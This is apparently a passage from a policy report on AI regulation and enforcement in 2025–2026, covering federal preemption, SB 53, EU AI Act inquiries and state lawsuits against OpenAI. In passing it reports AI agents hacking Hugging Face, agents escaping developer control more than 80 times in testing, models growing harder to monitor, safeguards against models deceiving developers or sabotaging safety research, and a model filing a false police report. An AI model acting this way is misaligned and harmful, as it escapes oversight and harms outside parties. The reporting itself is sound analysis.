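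### Federal preemption and federal penalties

A successful campaign for federal preemption could free companies from the state rules negotiated in California and New York. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, Dayen reported.

President Trump signed his executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to create a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to identify state laws they considered burdensome and recommend legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law,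 and there is little federal law on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. Federal legislation would be a much surer way to override state laws.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules, and both state acts still stood. But the threat of being overridden could affect states before any court or Congress acts, because legislators have less reason to fight for a strict law if they expect to lose it within a year.

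OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's law. SB 53 as enacted allows a narrower version of this. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's, but only for incident reporting, and only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

Some members of Congress want larger penalties instead. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a bill with daily penalties, and Representative Lori Trahan's Frontier Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. By the fourth day, the maximum fine for one violation under Trahan's bill would exceed New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

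Federal preemption could strengthen or weaken enforcement, depending on what replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the expected penalty under it would fall to zero. If Congress substituted daily fines, the maximum penalty would rise, but one federal agency might replace two independent attorneys general. A company that influenced California's attorney general would still face New York's, whereas influence over a single federal enforcer could protect it nationwide.

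### What legislative histories can prove

Drafts are good evidence of the order of events. New York's amendments copied large parts of California's SB 53, and the San Francisco Public Press estimated that the industry-friendly provisions matched by about 95%. This proves where the wording came from but not who wanted it in New York, since a governor's lawyer can copy a public statute without a lobbyist's help.

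Whether a bill appears to have been weakened can depend on which draft it is compared with. SB 53 gained audits and a $10 million penalty in July 2025 and had lost both by early September. Measured from the July committee hearing, the bill lost two of its strongest provisions, but compared with the draft Wiener brought to that hearing, it gained a penalty and lost no audits. Legislators sometimes add a strict provision to concede later, so the strictest draft may never have had a realistic chance of passing.

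Histories of lobbying also tend to leave out the requests that failed. If companies ask for 50 changes to a bill and get ten, a list of those ten would look like proof of control, even though legislators refused the other 40. But the companies may have made the refused requests as bargaining positions and never expected to win them, so the success rate doesn't measure influence either.

The strongest evidence of why a bill changed is an explanation from someone who had the power to change it. Wiener gave one when he credited Anthropic with amendments to SB 1047, though he may also have wanted to show other companies that he was listening. Nobody has explained why SB 53's definition of theft was narrowed, and the correspondence that might explain it is secret. California could easily fix part of this problem by publishing each late amendment with the name of whoever requested it. Companies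 could still call the governor privately, but legislators would have to disclose when they accepted a company's wording.

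## The first enforcement cases against AI developers

By early December 2026, no regulator had publicly fined a frontier developer under SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The cases so far rest mostly on older laws about consumer protection, nuisance, privacy and exports. Those laws allow much stronger remedies than SB 53, but two of the cases have already ended in reversals.

### The Commission's questions

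The European Commission's AI Office starts a case by asking a developer for documents and information. If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then ask the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer for breaking the rules or for refusing to cooperate at any earlier step.

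So far, the Commission has publicly taken only the first step. According to Mätzler, who represents AI developers in the EU, it asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about safety duties in its August 24 requests. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had recently, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These were basic questions for November, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission may have been checking earlier reports, but officials should already have had at least some of the answers, because the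 act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

Three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the later steps too. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Answers to the November questions have the same weakness, but officials can at least check OpenAI's against a statement by California's attorney general, who says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower number, officials could ask why.

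Besides its 36-person evaluation unit, the office now has a lead scientific adviser and channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so national authorities can't add to its enforcement capacity. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the act, but many of the EU's 27 governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. If a company uses a frontier model for something the act bans, such as social scoring, some countries may not yet have anyone ready to take the case.

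No fine or recall had followed by early December. After four months, it is too soon to infer leniency, since the Commission took seven years to fine Google over its shopping results.

### An early complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The group said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework called for protections to keep such models from deceiving the developer or sabotaging safety research.

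OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

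A rule a company wrote for itself is hard to enforce. To win this case, the attorney general would have to prove what OpenAI's wording meant. If OpenAI's reading were right, he would also have to prove that the model had an ability OpenAI says it can't definitively measure. OpenAI has far more evidence than he does on both points. Even if he won, the fine would be small, and OpenAI could rewrite the framework the next day.

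The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and by early December it had not announced any action on the complaint. Outsiders can't tell whether the office is still investigating or has dropped the matter. The Midas Project can't itself bring the case under SB 53.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

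The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly something that harms or endangers a whole community.

SB 53 could still be relevant, because a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law. Some of Bonta's allegations also resemble SB 53 violations. For example, he claims that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

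But SB 53's reporting rules fit the July attack badly. There is no sign that the attack injured anyone, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if no one is injured, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The July test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception might not apply. Bonta would then have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI also says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, which would have delayed the 15-day reporting period.

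Another duty under SB 53 may be more relevant. According to the National Law Review, large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OpenAI's summaries from before July might show what the company knew about its experimental models, but they are confidential.

Bonta told reporters that the law is the same for "a car or a toy" and forbids testing dangerous things without proper safeguards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). One advantage of relying on general law is that AI companies didn't help write it. California's nuisance law dates from 1872, so the late changes to SB 53's penalties and definitions don't limit it.

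### What California could win

The maximum fine under SB 53 would be modest, at about $80 million if a court treated each of the 80 or so losses of control as a separate violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count many more violations, for example one for each misleading message that reached a consumer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court found that OpenAI had committed one violation for each of a million Californians, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be $2.5 billion.

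Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Unlike SB 53's fine, that sum would have no fixed limit. It would be hard to calculate because the agents ran on experimental models that no customer was paying for. OpenAI's gain was probably the time and money it saved by testing them with too few safeguards.

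The nuisance claim may matter most, because it would let a court order a company to end the danger, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The court could, for example, require OpenAI to isolate its test systems better or to let an independent monitor inspect them.

But nuisance cases can be slow and unpredictable. Several California cities and counties used the same theory against makers of lead paint, in a case that began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it thought the state had applied the theory too broadly. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company's servers doesn't harm the whole public.

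OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta describes OpenAI's cooperation differently. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can compare the subpoenas with the replies, so this should be one of the easier disputes to settle. If Bonta is right, even a state with subpoena powers had to sue without knowing how many incidents there had been.

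### Other states and private groups

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, mainly over harm to people who use ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state made ten claims, including negligence and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable. The same office had opened a criminal investigation in April, accusing OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

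By mid-November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers about the July attack. The attorneys general of Florida and Pennsylvania are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat. To stop all these cases, a company would have to win over many independent officials from both parties. Congress could override state AI laws, but most of the cases could continue unless it also overrode general consumer and nuisance law.

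Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, as four nonprofits did on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than money. It cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a good argument for court orders, since damages that large might never be paid.

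The nonprofits may have trouble getting a court to hear their case, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property, and much of the complaint is about disasters that haven't happened. One of the nonprofits' lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, so the revolving door can also lead former officials to work on lawsuits against the industry.

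### Federal power without published criteria

The federal government has taken AI models off the market without first going to court. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode.

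If the developer in the earlier worked example earned a quarter of its revenue from two models, having them withdrawn for 19 days would cost it about $260 million.

Also in June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's article describes the system as licensing in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

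Suppose two companies submit models with identical test results, and officials clear one in three days and hold the other for 30. If the government had published its criteria, the second company could show it had met them. Without published criteria, officials can say the models differed in some way they can't discuss. They might be rewarding a donor, punishing a critic or responding to a real security problem, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

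Politics can therefore make enforcement harsher as well as weaker. Anthropic was a plausible political target, since it had backed stronger AI rules and the president's AI adviser had publicly attacked it. But its models may also have been dangerous. The open letter to EU leaders named Mythos, an Anthropic model, as the leading example of AI with dangerous hacking abilities. The public record doesn't show whether politics or safety mattered more.

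Unwritten criteria also encourage lobbying, because a company may have to meet officials privately to learn what they want. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has reason to avoid criticizing them. Some secrecy is justified, since details of hacking tests could help attackers, but the government could publish its deadlines, the kinds of risk it considers and the names of the people who make the decisions.

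The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reversed an AI case after its leadership changed. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC alleged that the reviews included false details that would deceive shoppers. That December, the FTC issued an order barring Rytr from offering the review-generating service. A year later it set the order aside, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan and saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

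Andrew Ferguson had voted against the Rytr case in 2024 and was the FTC's chairman when it dropped the order. His view of the law hadn't changed, so the reversal looks more like the result of a change of government than of capture by a small software company. The reversal still gives other companies a reason to delay their cases until after an election. Unlike the officials running the testing framework, the FTC published its reasons, so critics can challenge them.

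### Italy's ban and fine

Italy's data protection authority used both an order and a fine against OpenAI, and the order worked much better. In March 2023 the authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

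The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, 21 months after the order, partly because it thought OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The clearest results of the case were the changes OpenAI had made in the first month.

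### Speed, evidence and staff

The table compares the cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Speed | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's questions | Asked about four months after the July attack | Developers' answers | No penalty |
| Midas Project's complaint | Made within about a week of the model's release | OpenAI's framework and safety report | No public action after ten months |
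| California's lawsuit | Under four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack | OpenAI's statements and partial answers to subpoenas | Pending |
| Florida's lawsuit | About two months after the criminal investigation began | Users' experiences and OpenAI's public statements | Pending |
| Commerce Department and Anthropic | Models withdrawn for 19 days | Not public | Models restored |
| FTC and Rytr | Final order in three months | The tool's output and customers' use of it | Order set aside a year later |
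| Italy's order | Changes within about four weeks | The authority's initial findings | Service restored with new protections |
| Italy's fine | 21 months | The authority's full investigation | Annulled 15 months later |

The two orders that took AI products off the market had effects within weeks, while the only fine was annulled. Regulators could act quickly because they didn't have to prove their case to a judge first. That also makes such orders riskier than fines, because a company can lose a lot of revenue before anyone tests the government's reasons.

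Staff numbers don't explain the differences in speed. The EU's 36-person unit only asked questions, while California filed a lawsuit that listed eight state lawyers under Bonta. But filing a lawsuit takes fewer people than winning one, and in this case the attack was public and OpenAI had described much of it. A skipped safety assessment would be much harder to discover without a whistleblower or technical staff.

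These cases reveal little about capture. Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under an agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He sued the company anyway, which is some evidence against the idea that California protects its largest AI companies. But the attack had made headlines worldwide, so ignoring it would have been politically difficult. Capture is more likely to affect cases that the public never hears about.

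Bonta's choice of defendant doesn't show favoritism either. The nonprofits' complaint also describes incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police, but Bonta sued only OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, which is serious enough to explain the difference. It would be much more suspicious if he took no action over an equally serious attack by a better-connected company's agents.
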